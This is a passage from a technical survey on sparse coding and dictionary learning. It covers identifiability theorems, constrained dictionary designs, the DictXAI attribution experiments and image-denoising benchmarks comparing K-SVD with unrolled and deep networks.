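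The coherence rule is so much stricter because its proof assumes the worst case at every step: every other atom overlaps with the chosen one by the maximum amount, and the effects of these overlaps all add up. In a random dictionary, most overlaps are far smaller and their signs vary. For a typical set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, ‖Dz‖² is between about 0.46 and 1.75 times ‖z‖², according to random matrix theory. Two 40-atom codes that together use such a set can therefore differ by at most about three times the noise.

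Learned atoms are not random, however, so they still need checking. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate restricted isometry property, which has to hold only for the atoms that any two observed codes use between them. To estimate it, they take the 2s atoms with the strongest encoder outputs for a data point, compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between those atoms, and average the squared deviations of the eigenvalues from 1. For 80 random atoms the expected value is 79/768 ≈ 0.103, and their models trained on data from a random dictionary scored between 0.098 and 0.106. An average can hide a serious problem, though. If two of the 80 atoms were identical, their weights would be interchangeable, yet the score would rise by only 0.025.

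In the same experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested uniqueness directly by training several sparse autoencoders from different random starts on noiseless data generated from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. For each pair of copies of their best version, which refines each code over five steps, they divided the number of active atoms the copies shared by the number active in either. This ratio averaged 0.997, and the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.999. The codes were thus almost unique in practice, even far outside the range where the coherence rule guarantees uniqueness.

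A standard sparse autoencoder scored only 0.113 on the same data. It allows only positive weights, although the data had both signs, and its encoder computes the code in a single step. Repeated fits may therefore disagree because of the fitting method, so disagreement doesn't prove ambiguity either. The only direct proof is a second code as sparse and accurate as the original. Random atoms are an easy case. When the true atoms came in clusters, the best version's score fell to 0.873, and repeated fits agree much less on activations from real networks.

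### Recovering an unknown dictionary

The discussion so far assumed that the dictionary is known. An unknown dictionary is identifiable only if its atoms appear in varied combinations in the data. If two atoms always occur together, any other two directions in the plane they span fit the data equally well.

Varied combinations remove this freedom for geometric reasons. Suppose every code uses two atoms. All points made from atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and all points made from atoms 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of atom 1. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this idea into a theorem for overcomplete dictionaries. They assume that there is no noise and that no two s-atom codes give the same point under the original dictionary. If the data contain s + 1 random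 points for every possible set of s atoms, then with probability one, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with s-atom codes has the same atoms. The theorem places no further conditions on the other dictionary.

This takes (s + 1) times as many points as there are sets of s atoms. That is 11 million points for the 256-atom patch dictionary with three atoms per patch, and about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 atoms with 40 per code. These counts are sufficient but not necessary. For the K-SVD test with 30 atoms and seven per signal, the theorem's count is 16 million signals, but K-SVD recovered at least 94% of the atoms from 1,000 signals when the noise was low.

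Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, every dictionary that fits the data to within the noise has atoms close to the true ones, with an error proportional to the noise. Arranging the atoms in a circle and using each run of s neighbours is enough, so the data need only K combinations of atoms instead of every one, though each still needs many points. Some atoms remain recoverable even if the learned dictionary is somewhat too large.

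They also give an example in which the data determine the dictionary but not every code. It has six atoms in five dimensions: the five coordinate directions e₁ to e₅, and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. If the data combine only neighbouring atoms on the circle, the theorem guarantees recovery of all six. But the point v − e₅, which combines two neighbours, also equals e₁ + e₃, so it has two codes that use two atoms each. Two fits with the same atoms can therefore have different codes, and the codes need a separate check.

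A unique dictionary can still have unreadable atoms. Hillar and Sommer show that atoms learned from natural image patches look like noise when a random matrix has first compressed each patch to half its size. But the codes match those of the original patches, and correlating the codes with the uncompressed images recovers the familiar edges.

None of these theorems provides a practical way to find the dictionary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) provides one for a simpler case, with exactly as many atoms as dimensions and no noise. The paper assumes that each weight is nonzero at random, independently of the others. Each row of the code matrix Z lists one atom's weights across all the data points. Since D is square and invertible, these rows are weighted sums of the rows of the data matrix X. Mixing two rows of Z usually gives a row with more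 nonzero entries, because the two are nonzero in different places. So, with high probability, the sparsest nonzero weighted sums of the rows of X are the rows of Z.

This argument needs only about m log m data points, up to a constant factor. Far fewer would not be enough when codes are very sparse, because each atom has to appear at least once. For 64 atoms, m log m is 266, while the count based on all sets of eight atoms is 40 billion. To find the sparse rows efficiently, Spielman and colleagues replace the number of nonzero entries with the ℓ1 norm and solve one linear program for each data point or pair of points. Their proof for this algorithm requires about m² log² m points and at most about √m atoms per code. They also proved that algorithms of this kind fail with more than about √(m log m) atoms per code.

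Gribonval and colleagues studied the case closest to practice, in which the dictionary is overcomplete, the data are noisy and include some outliers that don't fit the model, and the objective is the usual squared error plus an ℓ1 penalty with weight λ. They assume that each code uses a random set of s atoms, with weights that are uncorrelated, bounded and not too close to zero. They also require that no atom's overlaps with any s others add up to more than ¼. With about mK³ data points, the objective then has, with high probability, a local minimum near the true dictionary. If there is no noise, lowering λ brings this minimum as close to the true dictionary as desired. With noise, halving the error generally takes four times as many points.

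The theorem shows that a good solution exists, but an algorithm that doesn't start near it may settle in a different minimum. The theorem also can't certify a real dictionary, because its constants are too large. One condition requires a ratio that is at most 1 to exceed a quantity that depends on the dictionary. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, that quantity is at least 9 by the Welch bound, even with one atom per code. The theorem is more useful for estimating how difficulty grows. For example, doubling the number of atoms multiplies the sufficient amount of data by eight. Gribonval and colleagues think the limit on overcompleteness probably comes from using coherence in the proof.

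### Guarantees for deep networks

Garfinkle and Hillar remarked that few such uniqueness guarantees existed for deep learning. Papyan and colleagues tried to extend some to convolutional networks by treating these networks as a way to find sparse codes. In their multilayer convolutional sparse coding model, an image X is a sparse combination of small atoms placed at different positions, X = D₁Γ₁. The code Γ₁ is itself a sparse combination of atoms from another dictionary, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, and so on. On handwritten digits, a three-layer version learned short edges and blobs, then longer curves, then large parts of digits. It could represent one digit with 209 of the smallest pieces, 47 of the middle ones, or 10 of the largest.

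The link to networks comes from thresholding, the crudest way of finding a code. Thresholding takes the dot product of the data with every atom and sets small results to zero. With nonnegative weights, the estimate is ReLU(D₁ᵀX − t), where t is the threshold. This is a network layer with weights D₁ᵀ and bias −t, and repeating the step with D₂ gives the next layer. Ba (2018), in *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS²P)*, shows that such a layer solves the nonnegative ℓ1 problem exactly when the atoms are orthogonal. Otherwise, overlaps between atoms distort the result, as they did for the autoencoder filters on charts.

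Papyan and colleagues proved conditions under which layered thresholding finds the correct nonzero positions at every layer. They count nonzero weights locally, within the part of the code that affects one patch, because a limit on the whole image would be far too strict. Without noise, the guarantee requires the first layer to have fewer than ½(1 + r/μ) nonzero weights in each such part, where r is the smallest nonzero weight divided by the largest. At μ = 0.05, this allows ten nonzero weights if they are all equal, but only one if the smallest is a tenth of the largest. The theorem applies to hard thresholding, which leaves large values unchanged, whereas a ReLU with a negative bias also shrinks them.

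The conditions are harder to meet in deeper layers, because each layer works from the previous layer's imperfect estimate. Suppose that μ is 0.05, all nonzero weights equal 1, five of them affect each patch, and at most four lie within any one patch of the code. Even with a noiseless image, overlaps between atoms produce an error of up to √4 × 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 0.4 in the first layer. This error lowers the second layer's limit by 0.4/0.05 = 8, from 10.5 to 2.5, so the guarantee no longer covers codes with five nonzero weights affecting each patch.

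Solving an ℓ1 problem at each layer removes the dependence on r and gives exact codes for noiseless data, provided each layer has fewer than ⅓(1 + 1/μ) local nonzeros. With noise, the error bound grows by a factor of 7.5√p per layer, where p is the number of nonzeros in a patch of the code. For p = 4, the bound after three layers is 3,375 times the original noise. Papyan and colleagues attribute this growth to solving the layers one after another and cite a joint method that avoids it. The ℓ1 version is also no longer an ordinary forward pass, since ten layers with 50 solver steps each amount to a 500-layer network.

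Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy these conditions, because ordinary training reduces prediction errors and nothing in that objective keeps the filters' overlaps low. The digit dictionaries came from a procedure designed for the model, so they are not evidence about standard classifiers. In a first layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, each filter has 27 values, so the Welch bound gives μ ≥ 0.147. The thresholding theorem then applies only if at most three of the 1,600 outputs that affect a patch are nonzero, which is under 0.2%.

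The analysis also takes the filters as given and, as Ba points out, doesn't guarantee that they can be learned. Ba proved that purpose-built algorithms can recover a whole cascade of dictionaries with high probability if every dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and all of them have sparse atoms, except the one that produces the data. The more data-efficient algorithm requires the number of units to be roughly squared at each deeper layer, so 100 units would lead to 10,000 and then 100 million. Ba's simulations suggest that this requirement comes from the proof technique and that smaller layers would be enough.

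## Designing atoms under constraints

The methods described so far let atoms take whatever shape best fits the data. A designer can also give atoms specific properties, either by defining the atoms with formulas or by restricting what the learning procedure can choose.

### Analytic and trained dictionaries

*Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling* (Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad, 2010) divides dictionaries by the source of their atoms. Analytic dictionaries come from a mathematical model of the data, while trained dictionaries come from examples, as in K-SVD. Fourier and wavelet dictionaries are both analytic. The Fourier dictionary consists of waves that span the whole signal. It suits signals that are smooth everywhere, but a single sudden jump requires waves of every frequency. A wavelet dictionary consists of shifted and stretched copies of one short wave, so a jump affects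 only the atoms near it.

Analytic dictionaries usually come with proofs about how fast the error shrinks as codes get longer, and with fast algorithms that never multiply by the full matrix D. But they work only as well as the underlying model. Wavelets are optimal for one-dimensional signals made of smooth pieces with a few jumps, but not for images, where the jumps lie along edges. Mathematicians had to devise new atoms, such as the elongated curvelets, to represent edges efficiently. Trained dictionaries adapt to such structure automatically and gave the best results in many applications, but they have no known structure of their own and no fast algorithm. Constrained training is a compromise between the two. It has fewer free parameters than unconstrained training, so according to Rubinstein and colleagues, it needs fewer examples and meets fewer local minima.

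### Non-negative atoms and codes

When data are amounts, such as light intensities or concentrations, a negative contribution may have no meaning, so the designer can require every entry of D and Z to be zero or more. Atoms then cannot cancel one another, and any atom used in a code remains visible in the reconstruction. Aharon and colleagues explain that, without subtraction, atoms become sparser and form the building blocks of the data. An earlier non-negative method, applied to face photographs, produced atoms that each covered parts of a face.

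Their non-negative K-SVD changes both steps of the algorithm. To find the codes, it repeatedly multiplies each weight zⱼ by the ratio

(Dᵀx)ⱼ / ((DᵀDz)ⱼ + λ)

which cannot be negative if D, x and z are not. To update an atom, it computes the singular vectors of the error matrix E as before and sets their negative entries to zero. It then alternates between the best atom for the current weights and the best weights for the current atom, again setting negative entries to zero each time.

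Suppose the columns of E are (2, −1) and (4, −2). Ordinary K-SVD fits both exactly with the atom (2, −1)/√5. The non-negative version uses the atom (1, 0) with weights 2 and 4, leaving a squared error of 5 out of 25. The constraint does much less harm when the data are sums of positive parts. Aharon and colleagues drew the ten digits as small images, shifted each to nine positions, and mixed five of these 90 atoms at a time to make 3,000 signals. The learned dictionary differed from the true one by about 7% without noise and 10% with noise. The algorithm was given the exact number of atoms in each signal, which made the task easier.

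Non-negativity also affects coherence, because two non-negative atoms are orthogonal only if no pixel is nonzero in both. Atoms that share pixels therefore always have a positive inner product.

### Atoms built from simpler atoms

Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, noticed that K-SVD atoms learned from photographs look regular, although nothing in the algorithm requires this. They therefore proposed that each atom should itself have a sparse code over a fixed analytic dictionary B:

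D = BA, with at most p nonzero entries in each column of A

Training changes only A. For one atom, the task is to find a sparse column a and a list of weights g for which Bagᵀ is close to the error matrix E. If g has length 1, then

‖E − Bagᵀ‖² = ‖Eg − Ba‖² + a constant

so the best a is a sparse code of the single vector Eg over B. Updating an atom thus becomes the same kind of problem as coding a patch. Learning an unrestricted dictionary first and then approximating its atoms over B is simpler, but performed poorly.

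The main test used blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 values from medical CT scans, with 1,000 atoms. An explicit dictionary would contain 512,000 numbers. A sparse dictionary with p = 16 needs 16 weights and 16 positions per atom, or 32,000 numbers. The base B adds almost no numbers to this total, because all 1,000 of its atoms are products of the same ten one-dimensional waves, each 8 values long.

The structure also reduces computation. Finding the dot products of one block with all the atoms takes 512,000 multiplications if D is explicit. With the sparse dictionary, a computer can apply the ten waves along each axis in turn, which takes 5,120 + 6,400 + 8,000 = 19,520 multiplications, and then combine the results with another 16,000, about one-fourteenth as many in total. The speedup is smaller in practice because computers handle scattered entries inefficiently. If each of the 16,000 takes as long as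 seven ordinary multiplications, as Rubinstein and colleagues estimated for their machine, the speedup is about fourfold.

In the first experiments, Sparse K-SVD removed noise from the scans 10 to 20 times faster than K-SVD. Rubinstein (2010) reported in *Sparsity-Based Signal Models and the Sparse K-SVD Algorithm* that, with newer implementations of both, Sparse K-SVD took 11.5 minutes on one scan at a moderate noise level, while K-SVD took 48.6 minutes.

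How much the constraint worsened the fit depended on the amount of data. On the three-dimensional blocks, sparse K-SVD matched or beat ordinary K-SVD at every noise level, because the unrestricted atoms overfitted the noisy training blocks. Dictionaries with p = 8 began to fall behind as the training set grew, while those with p = 16 or 24 continued to improve. On flat 8 × 8 patches with p = 6, where an unrestricted atom has only 64 values to learn, the constraint increased the squared error by up to about 10% at low noise.

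A sparse atom also combines a few known parts, which makes it easier to interpret when those parts have a meaning. Rubinstein gives the example of a dictionary of musical notes, where each atom combines a base frequency with its overtones.

### Atoms that can appear anywhere

A patch dictionary needs separate atoms for the same edge at different positions. Convolutional sparse coding, which Papyan and colleagues stacked in layers, avoids this by letting each of a few small filters appear anywhere in the image:

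X = d₁ ∗ Z₁ + d₂ ∗ Z₂ + …

The sparse map Zᵢ records where filter dᵢ occurs and how strongly, and the operation ∗ places a weighted copy of the filter at each position. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, 64 filters of 11 by 11 pixels generate about 4.2 million atoms from 7,744 learned numbers, but a reader has only the 64 filters to interpret.

However, shifted copies of a smooth filter are nearly identical. Simon and Elad (2019), in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images*, use this to explain why the model removes noise from photographs far less well than methods that treat patches separately. If a constant filter is 11 samples long, copies one sample apart share 10 of their 11 samples, so the coherence μ is at least 10/11, and the uniqueness rule ½(1 + 1/μ) allows only one active atom in each neighbourhood. Photographs consist mostly of smooth regions, so a dictionary needs smooth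 filters to represent them sparsely. The model's successful applications avoid the conflict by removing the smooth part of the image first.

Simon and Elad's remedy is to place filters only every q samples. With q = 8, neighbouring copies of the constant filter share 3 of 11 samples, and the rule allows two active atoms. The spacing restricts where a pattern can start, so they compute a separate code for every possible offset of the grid and average the results. The average removes noise better than a single code, but it is no longer sparse because it combines many codes (64 for an image with q = 8). A designer who wants a short description therefore has to accept a worse reconstruction.

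### Low coherence and tight frames

K-SVD replaces atoms that are too similar, but the replacements may resemble one another. Sigg, Dikk and Buhmann (2012), in *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence*, instead add a penalty to the dictionary update:

minimize ‖X − DZ‖² + γ‖DᵀD − I‖²

For atoms of unit length, the second term is the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of different atoms, counting each pair twice. Raising γ pushes the atoms apart, which makes codes longer because atoms can no longer cluster where the data are dense.

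Sigg and colleagues trained 1,000 atoms on 30,000 speech signals of 160 samples each. For a given number of atoms per code, their penalty consistently reduced the error on new recordings, whereas lowering K-SVD's replacement threshold increased it. They suggest this is because their method treats fit and overlap jointly. Another method, which separates pairs of atoms after each update, could not reach a coherence of 0.1 within 24 hours, because moving two atoms apart can bring them closer to others.

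The penalty controls a total, so it can miss a pair of identical atoms, as can the averaged score of Nelson and colleagues. A designer who needs the uniqueness guarantee still has to check the largest overlap.

*Optimized Compressed Sensing via Incoherent Frames Designed by Convex Optimization* (2015) describes a method that starts with an incoherent dictionary F₀ and learns only a rotation Q, so that D = QF₀. Rotation preserves the angles between atoms, so their largest overlap, the coherence, stays fixed. But a rotation in 64 dimensions has only 2,016 free parameters, compared with 8,064 for 128 unrestricted unit-length atoms.

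A tight frame instead satisfies DDᵀ = I, so every data point x equals D(Dᵀx) and its dot products with the atoms are an exact code. *CT Image Reconstruction by Spatial-Radon Domain Data-Driven Tight Frame Regularization* (2016) shows how to learn one in the square case, where the atoms are at right angles. The coding step computes DᵀX and sets small entries to zero to get the codes Z. The dictionary step takes the singular value decomposition XZᵀ = UΣVᵀ and sets D = UVᵀ. Each step solves its half of the problem exactly, without searching over sets of atoms. Cai, Ji and colleagues found that learned tight frames removed noise about as well as other overcomplete dictionaries and ran much faster.

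In an overcomplete tight frame, a signal's dot products with the atoms are usually not its sparsest code. For example, three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart and each of length √(2/3), form a tight frame. A unit vector along the first atom has dot products of 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41 with the three atoms. Using these as coefficients reproduces the vector exactly, but so does a multiple of the first atom alone. A tight frame therefore makes it easy to compute an exact code, but finding the sparsest one still requires a sparse coding algorithm.

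### Parametric atoms and model-independent concept dictionaries

A designer can also give all the atoms one formula and let them differ only in a few parameters. A Gabor atom is a striped patch that fades out from its centre:

d(p, q) = exp(−(p² + q²)/2σ²) · cos(2πνp/σ)

Here p and q are distances from the centre across and along the stripes, σ is the size, and ν sets the number of stripes. Shifting and rotating this pattern gives a family of atoms, each fully described by its position, angle and size, so nobody has to interpret them afterwards.

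Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, measured the loss of fit on images of handwritten digits. With the same ℓ1 price, 800 learned atoms gave a mean squared error of 0.017, while 10,001 Gabor atoms gave 0.032. Their method, DictXAI, explains a trained model's output in terms of atoms defined in the input data. It accepts three kinds of dictionary:

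- **Learned dictionaries** fit best, but their atoms have no formula and can overfit when data are scarce.
- **Analytic dictionaries**, such as the Gabor family, have atoms with known parameters but need many more of them.
- **Dictionaries of elementary constituents** contain measurements of real components, such as the spectra of pure substances. Each atom has a definite physical meaning, but the dictionary cannot represent anything missing from the collection.

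DictXAI first computes a sparse code of the input x. It then adds the remainder, x − Dz, as an extra atom with weight 1, so the atoms sum exactly to x and the model's output f(x) does not change. Finally, it divides the output among the atoms using an existing attribution method. The simplest one removes an atom and records how much the output falls:

Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − zⱼdⱼ)

Different attribution methods can assign different amounts of credit to the same atom. In the earlier threshold example, two atoms together produced an output of 0.2 and either alone produced nothing, so this formula assigns 0.2 to each, for a total of 0.4, twice the actual output. Shapley values, which average an atom's effect over every order of adding the atoms, assign 0.1 to each.

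Schnake and colleagues first tested whether atoms could isolate a misleading clue. They added a watermark to every training image of the digit 6, so networks learned to rely on it. They then ranked the atoms by how much of their attributed contribution fell on the watermark, removed the highest-ranked ones from the images, and trained again. On test images where the watermark no longer indicated a 6, accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of networks trained on clean data for all three watermark designs. The best results came from removing 1% to 6% of the atoms. Removing whole pixels or waves worked less well, partly because it damaged the digits.

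This is good evidence that learned atoms can separate a watermark from a digit, but weaker evidence that people would discover the problem, because the ranking used a mask marking the watermark's location. The reported accuracies are also the best points on curves measured on the test set.

Their second test used a network that classified ten-second heart recordings with 95% accuracy by the width of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. DictXAI described each recording with 150 of 300,000 parametric waveforms. Averages over 200 recordings per class suggested that the network detected wide complexes and otherwise output "narrow" by default. If so, noise that hides the complexes should push its outputs towards "narrow". Moderate noise did this, but extreme noise had the opposite effect. The explanation had predicted a dangerous failure, in which the network could miss a wide complex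 and classify it as normal.

Individual atoms in this dictionary are less trustworthy than the averages over width. The dictionary includes smooth bumps with 1,000 different widths, spaced about two samples apart on average. Bumps 1,000 and 1,002 samples wide are practically identical, so a tiny change in the signal can replace one with the other. Such a replacement barely affects the averages.

The third test used mass spectra of mixed microbes, with 48 reference spectra for each of 23 isolates. Schnake and colleagues asked which microbes made two mixtures appear similar. With raw spectra, the similarity was spread across many microbes, including some that were absent. After filtering, it came almost entirely from microbes present in both. Knowing the constituents can thus reveal a flaw in data preparation, but this example covers only one pair of mixtures. The method's general coding formula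 also permits negative weights, which are meaningless as amounts of microbes, so a non-negativity constraint would suit this case.

DictXAI can compare networks of different designs because its atoms belong to the input rather than to a particular network. It currently requires fixed-size inputs, which excludes raw text, and the number of atoms needed for fine detail can grow exponentially with the input's dimension.

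### Constraints on deep networks

Designers can also impose properties such as symmetry on a deep network and prove that they hold. A function f is invariant to a transformation T if f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x. Averaging any network's outputs over the four rotated copies of an image makes the result invariant to quarter turns, whatever the weights, because rotating the image only reorders the copies. Convolutional layers have a related property called equivariance. They apply the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output equally, apart from effects at the borders. A network cannot use information that its symmetry discards, so a classifier that is invariant to half turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9 that is the same shape upside down.

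Another provable property is a limit on how fast the output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y

A layer's weight matrix stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, and a ReLU never increases them. The product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant L for the whole network. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value guarantees L ≤ 1. If the highest class score then leads the next by 2, an input change smaller than 2/√2 ≈ 1.4 cannot alter the predicted class. But the network cannot separate similar inputs sharply. If two inputs are 0.1 apart, the gap between any two class scores can change by at most about 0.14 from one input to the other.

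A small change in the input can completely change a sparse code. Suppose a code may use only one of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (1, 0.99) gets the first atom and (1, 1.01) the second, so a change of 0.02 replaces the whole code. Schnake and colleagues prove a limited stability result for DictXAI. The sensitivity of the model's output to the weight of atom dⱼ is dⱼᵀ∇f(x), where ∇f is the gradient of the output. If ∇f is L-Lipschitz, this sensitivity changes by at most L‖dⱼ‖ per unit of change in the input. ReLU networks, including those in their digit and heart experiments, generally do not meet this condition, because their gradients jump when a unit switches on or off.

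Symmetry and Lipschitz bounds apply to a network's inputs, outputs and weights, which the designer can write down before training. Constraining one distributed feature is harder because the network has no variable for it. In a dictionary, requiring atom 12 to be non-negative means setting the constraint d₁₂ ≥ 0, which the algorithm can enforce after every update. To require the same of a network's feature for red, a researcher must first find that feature among the activations. Any direction the researcher identifies may stop representing red as training continues, and red may not correspond to a single direction. Schnake and colleagues add that internal representations usually do not match across network designs, so a constraint written for one network may have no counterpart in another.

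Even an exact constraint on a direction may not constrain the feature. Suppose two layers compute W₂W₁x with no nonlinearity between them. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Qᵀ, where Q is any rotation, rotates the directions between the layers but leaves every output unchanged. A rule about the first hidden unit can therefore hold in one version and fail in the other. A ReLU between the layers rules out most such rotations but does not assign meanings to the units. A designer can assign meanings with labelled examples, as in concept bottleneck models, but can only find out how well a unit tracks its concept on new data by testing it.

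## Measuring the accuracy lost by keeping the atoms explicit

Tasks where people have tried both dictionaries and deep networks make it easiest to measure how much accuracy a dictionary loses by having to rebuild data from its atoms. Image denoising is the clearest case. The K-SVD dictionary was briefly among the best methods for it, and researchers later rebuilt K-SVD as a trainable network.

### The K-SVD denoiser and the networks that overtook it

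In the standard test, researchers add random noise of known strength to a clean photograph, run a denoiser, and compare the output with the original. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/e)

Here e is the root-mean-square error in grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. All the denoising scores below are averages over BSD68, a set of 68 greyscale photographs, with noise of standard deviation 25. The noisy photographs score about 20.2 dB. With each additional decibel, the squared error is about a fifth smaller.

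Elad and Aharon's K-SVD denoiser of 2006 cuts the noisy image into overlapping 8-by-8-pixel patches and codes each one over 256 atoms with orthogonal matching pursuit. It stops adding atoms once the error is about as large as the noise alone would cause. Random noise matches no small set of atoms well, so most of it stays in the remainder, which the denoiser discards. It then averages the overlapping patches. Scetbon, Elad and Milanfar's *Deep K-SVD Denoising* (2019), a later rebuild of the method, lists the original's score as 28.28 dB with a dictionary learned in advance and 28.32 dB with one learned from the noisy image.

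Other methods without deep networks did somewhat better. BM3D, which processes groups of similar patches together, scores 28.57 dB, and the related WNNM scores 28.83 dB. Elad, Kawar and Vaksman (2023) recall in *Image Denoising* that very different methods were reaching similar scores by about 2010, and that some researchers suspected little improvement was left. Deep networks then outperformed all of these methods. DnCNN, which has 17 layers, scores 29.23 dB, and NLRNet, which also compares similar regions across the image, scores 29.41 dB.

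DnCNN beats K-SVD with a fixed dictionary by 0.95 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8.8 grey levels instead of 9.8. But the two methods differ in training as well as representation. K-SVD's atoms were chosen to describe patches sparsely, while DnCNN was trained on pairs of noisy and clean images to minimize the final error. Separating the two effects requires training the K-SVD denoiser the same way as DnCNN.

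### Unrolling an algorithm into layers

Training by gradient descent requires every step of a calculation to respond smoothly to small changes in its parameters, but matching pursuit makes abrupt choices between atoms. The two-step solver for ℓ1 codes, called iterative soft thresholding (ISTA), is more suitable. Starting from z = 0, it repeats

z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz), ηλ)

The term ηDᵀ(x − Dz), with step size η, reduces the error, and the function S shrinks each weight towards zero by ηλ.

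ISTA can be slow when atoms overlap. For the earlier pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9, a patch identical to the first atom, and λ = 0.1, the correct code is (0.9, 0). With η = 0.5, the first iteration gives (0.45, 0.40) and the seventh gives (0.60, 0.30). The second weight doesn't reach zero until the 44th iteration.

The same iteration can also be written as

z ← S((I − ηDᵀD)z + ηDᵀx, ηλ)

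This has the form of a network layer in which one matrix multiplies the previous activations, another multiplies the input, and a simple nonlinearity follows. Unrolling means writing a fixed number of iterations as that many layers. If D, η and λ remain the only parameters, the network is ISTA stopped early.

Gregor and LeCun went further in 2010 with LISTA, or learned ISTA. As *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) explains, LISTA replaces I − ηDᵀD with a free matrix Wₜ and ηDᵀ with a free matrix Wₑ. Training adjusts both matrices and the threshold so that the network's output matches known sparse codes. According to *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021), LISTA computed codes up to 100 times faster than ISTA in Gregor and LeCun's experiments.

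### Training the K-SVD denoiser end to end

Deep K-SVD keeps the steps of the 2006 denoiser but replaces matching pursuit with seven unrolled ISTA iterations that share one dictionary. Matching pursuit could stop at a different point for each patch. In place of that stopping rule, Scetbon and colleagues added a small ordinary network that predicts λ from each noisy patch. They started from a fixed dictionary of waves and trained everything together on 432 photographs to minimize the squared error of the final image.

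With the same patch size and number of atoms as before, Deep K-SVD scored 28.76 dB. Training for the task closed about half of the 0.95 dB gap while keeping the dictionary. Running the whole denoiser three times in a row raised the score to 28.96 dB. A version with 16 by 16 pixel patches and 1,024 atoms, run twice, reached 29.07 dB, 0.16 dB below DnCNN.

Scetbon and colleagues list 45,000 parameters for Deep K-SVD and 554,000 for DnCNN, but don't say which version of Deep K-SVD they counted. Their formula gives 32,865 for a single round with small patches. With the larger patches it gives about 525,000 even for one round, so the version closest to DnCNN in accuracy is not much smaller than DnCNN. Not all the parameters are atoms, either. In the small version, half of them belong to the network that predicts λ, which is no easier to interpret than any other network.

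The codes also stopped being sparse, which hurt readability more. Some patches used more than 64 atoms, which is more than an exact copy requires. Scetbon and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Suppose a noisy patch is equally likely to have come from atom a or atom b, each with weight 1. Choosing one of them gives an average squared error of ½‖a − b‖², while the blend ½a + ½b always gives ¼‖a − b‖². The blend has the lower expected error, even though the clean patch contained only one of the atoms. Training for squared error therefore favours codes that combine several possible explanations, so it would be a mistake to read such a code as a list of what the patch contains.

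A dictionary that adapts to each image can still give better results on unusual content. On Barbara, a well-known test photograph with distinctive textures, the original K-SVD scored 29.77 dB when it learned its atoms from the noisy image and 27.61 dB when it used a fixed dictionary. Deep K-SVD, which also uses the same atoms for every image, scored 29.36 dB.

### When the layers no longer match the dictionary

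Deep K-SVD uses the same matrix D to find the code and to rebuild the patch, whereas many unrolled networks, including LISTA, use different matrices for the two steps. In those networks, each atom's contribution to the output Dz is still known, but the reason an atom is active changes.

In the example with two similar atoms, an ISTA layer that receives the correct code (0.9, 0) returns it unchanged. If training raises one entry of Wₑ so that the second atom's response to this patch increases by 0.05, the layer turns (0.9, 0) into (0.9, 0.045), adding an atom that the patch doesn't need. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) proves in general that the solutions of the ℓ1 problem stay fixed under a LISTA layer only if the layer's matrices match the dictionary up to a step size. In any LISTA network that converges to these solutions, the deep layers must therefore approach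 ordinary ISTA steps, though free matrices can still speed up the early layers.

When a network is trained for another objective, such as denoising or classification, nothing guarantees that its codes solve the sparse coding problem for a given dictionary. The results about unique and stable codes then no longer apply to its output, because they only cover codes that solve that problem. Tolooshams and Ba kept the encoder tied to the dictionary, which let them prove that their network finds the correct set of active atoms and keeps it from layer to layer, provided the dictionary starts close enough to the true one and the data meet certain conditions.

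Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang (2021), in *CDLNet*, tested how well an unrolled network can perform when each layer has its own matrices. Their network uses small filters that can appear anywhere in the image. Its larger version scored 29.26 dB with 507,000 parameters, slightly ahead of DnCNN. But the final dictionary, with 169 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, accounts for only 8,281 of those parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the layers that compute the code. People can at least display CDLNet's filters as small pictures, which is much harder for DnCNN's filters because they combine many internal channels.

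The table puts these results together. CSCNet is Simon and Elad's network, which averages over shifted grids and reuses its matrices at every layer.

| Denoiser | Learned parameters | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| K-SVD, dictionary learned in advance | 16,384 | 28.28 |
| K-SVD, dictionary learned from each image | 16,384 per image | 28.32 |
| BM3D | none | 28.57 |
| Deep K-SVD, small patches, one round | 32,865 | 28.76 |
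| WNNM | none | 28.83 |
| Deep K-SVD, large patches, two rounds | at least 525,000 | 29.07 |
| CSCNet | 64,000 | 29.11 |
| CDLNet, small version | 64,000 | 29.11 |
| DnCNN | 556,000 | 29.23 |
| CDLNet, large version | 507,000 | 29.26 |
| NLRNet | 330,000 | 29.41 |

With 64,000 parameters, the small CDLNet was no more accurate than CSCNet despite using separate matrices for each layer, but it took 9 milliseconds per image instead of 143. Much of that saving comes from not processing every shifted copy of the image.

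The sparse coding structure also helps a network handle noise levels it wasn't trained on. In an ISTA layer, the threshold determines how strong a pattern has to be to count as more than noise, so it should depend on the noise level. Janjušević and colleagues therefore made each threshold a linear function of the noise level. After training on noise levels from 1 to 20, their network worked almost as well at level 50 as one trained for that level. A version of DnCNN trained on the same range failed at level 50.

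### One learned dictionary on ImageNet

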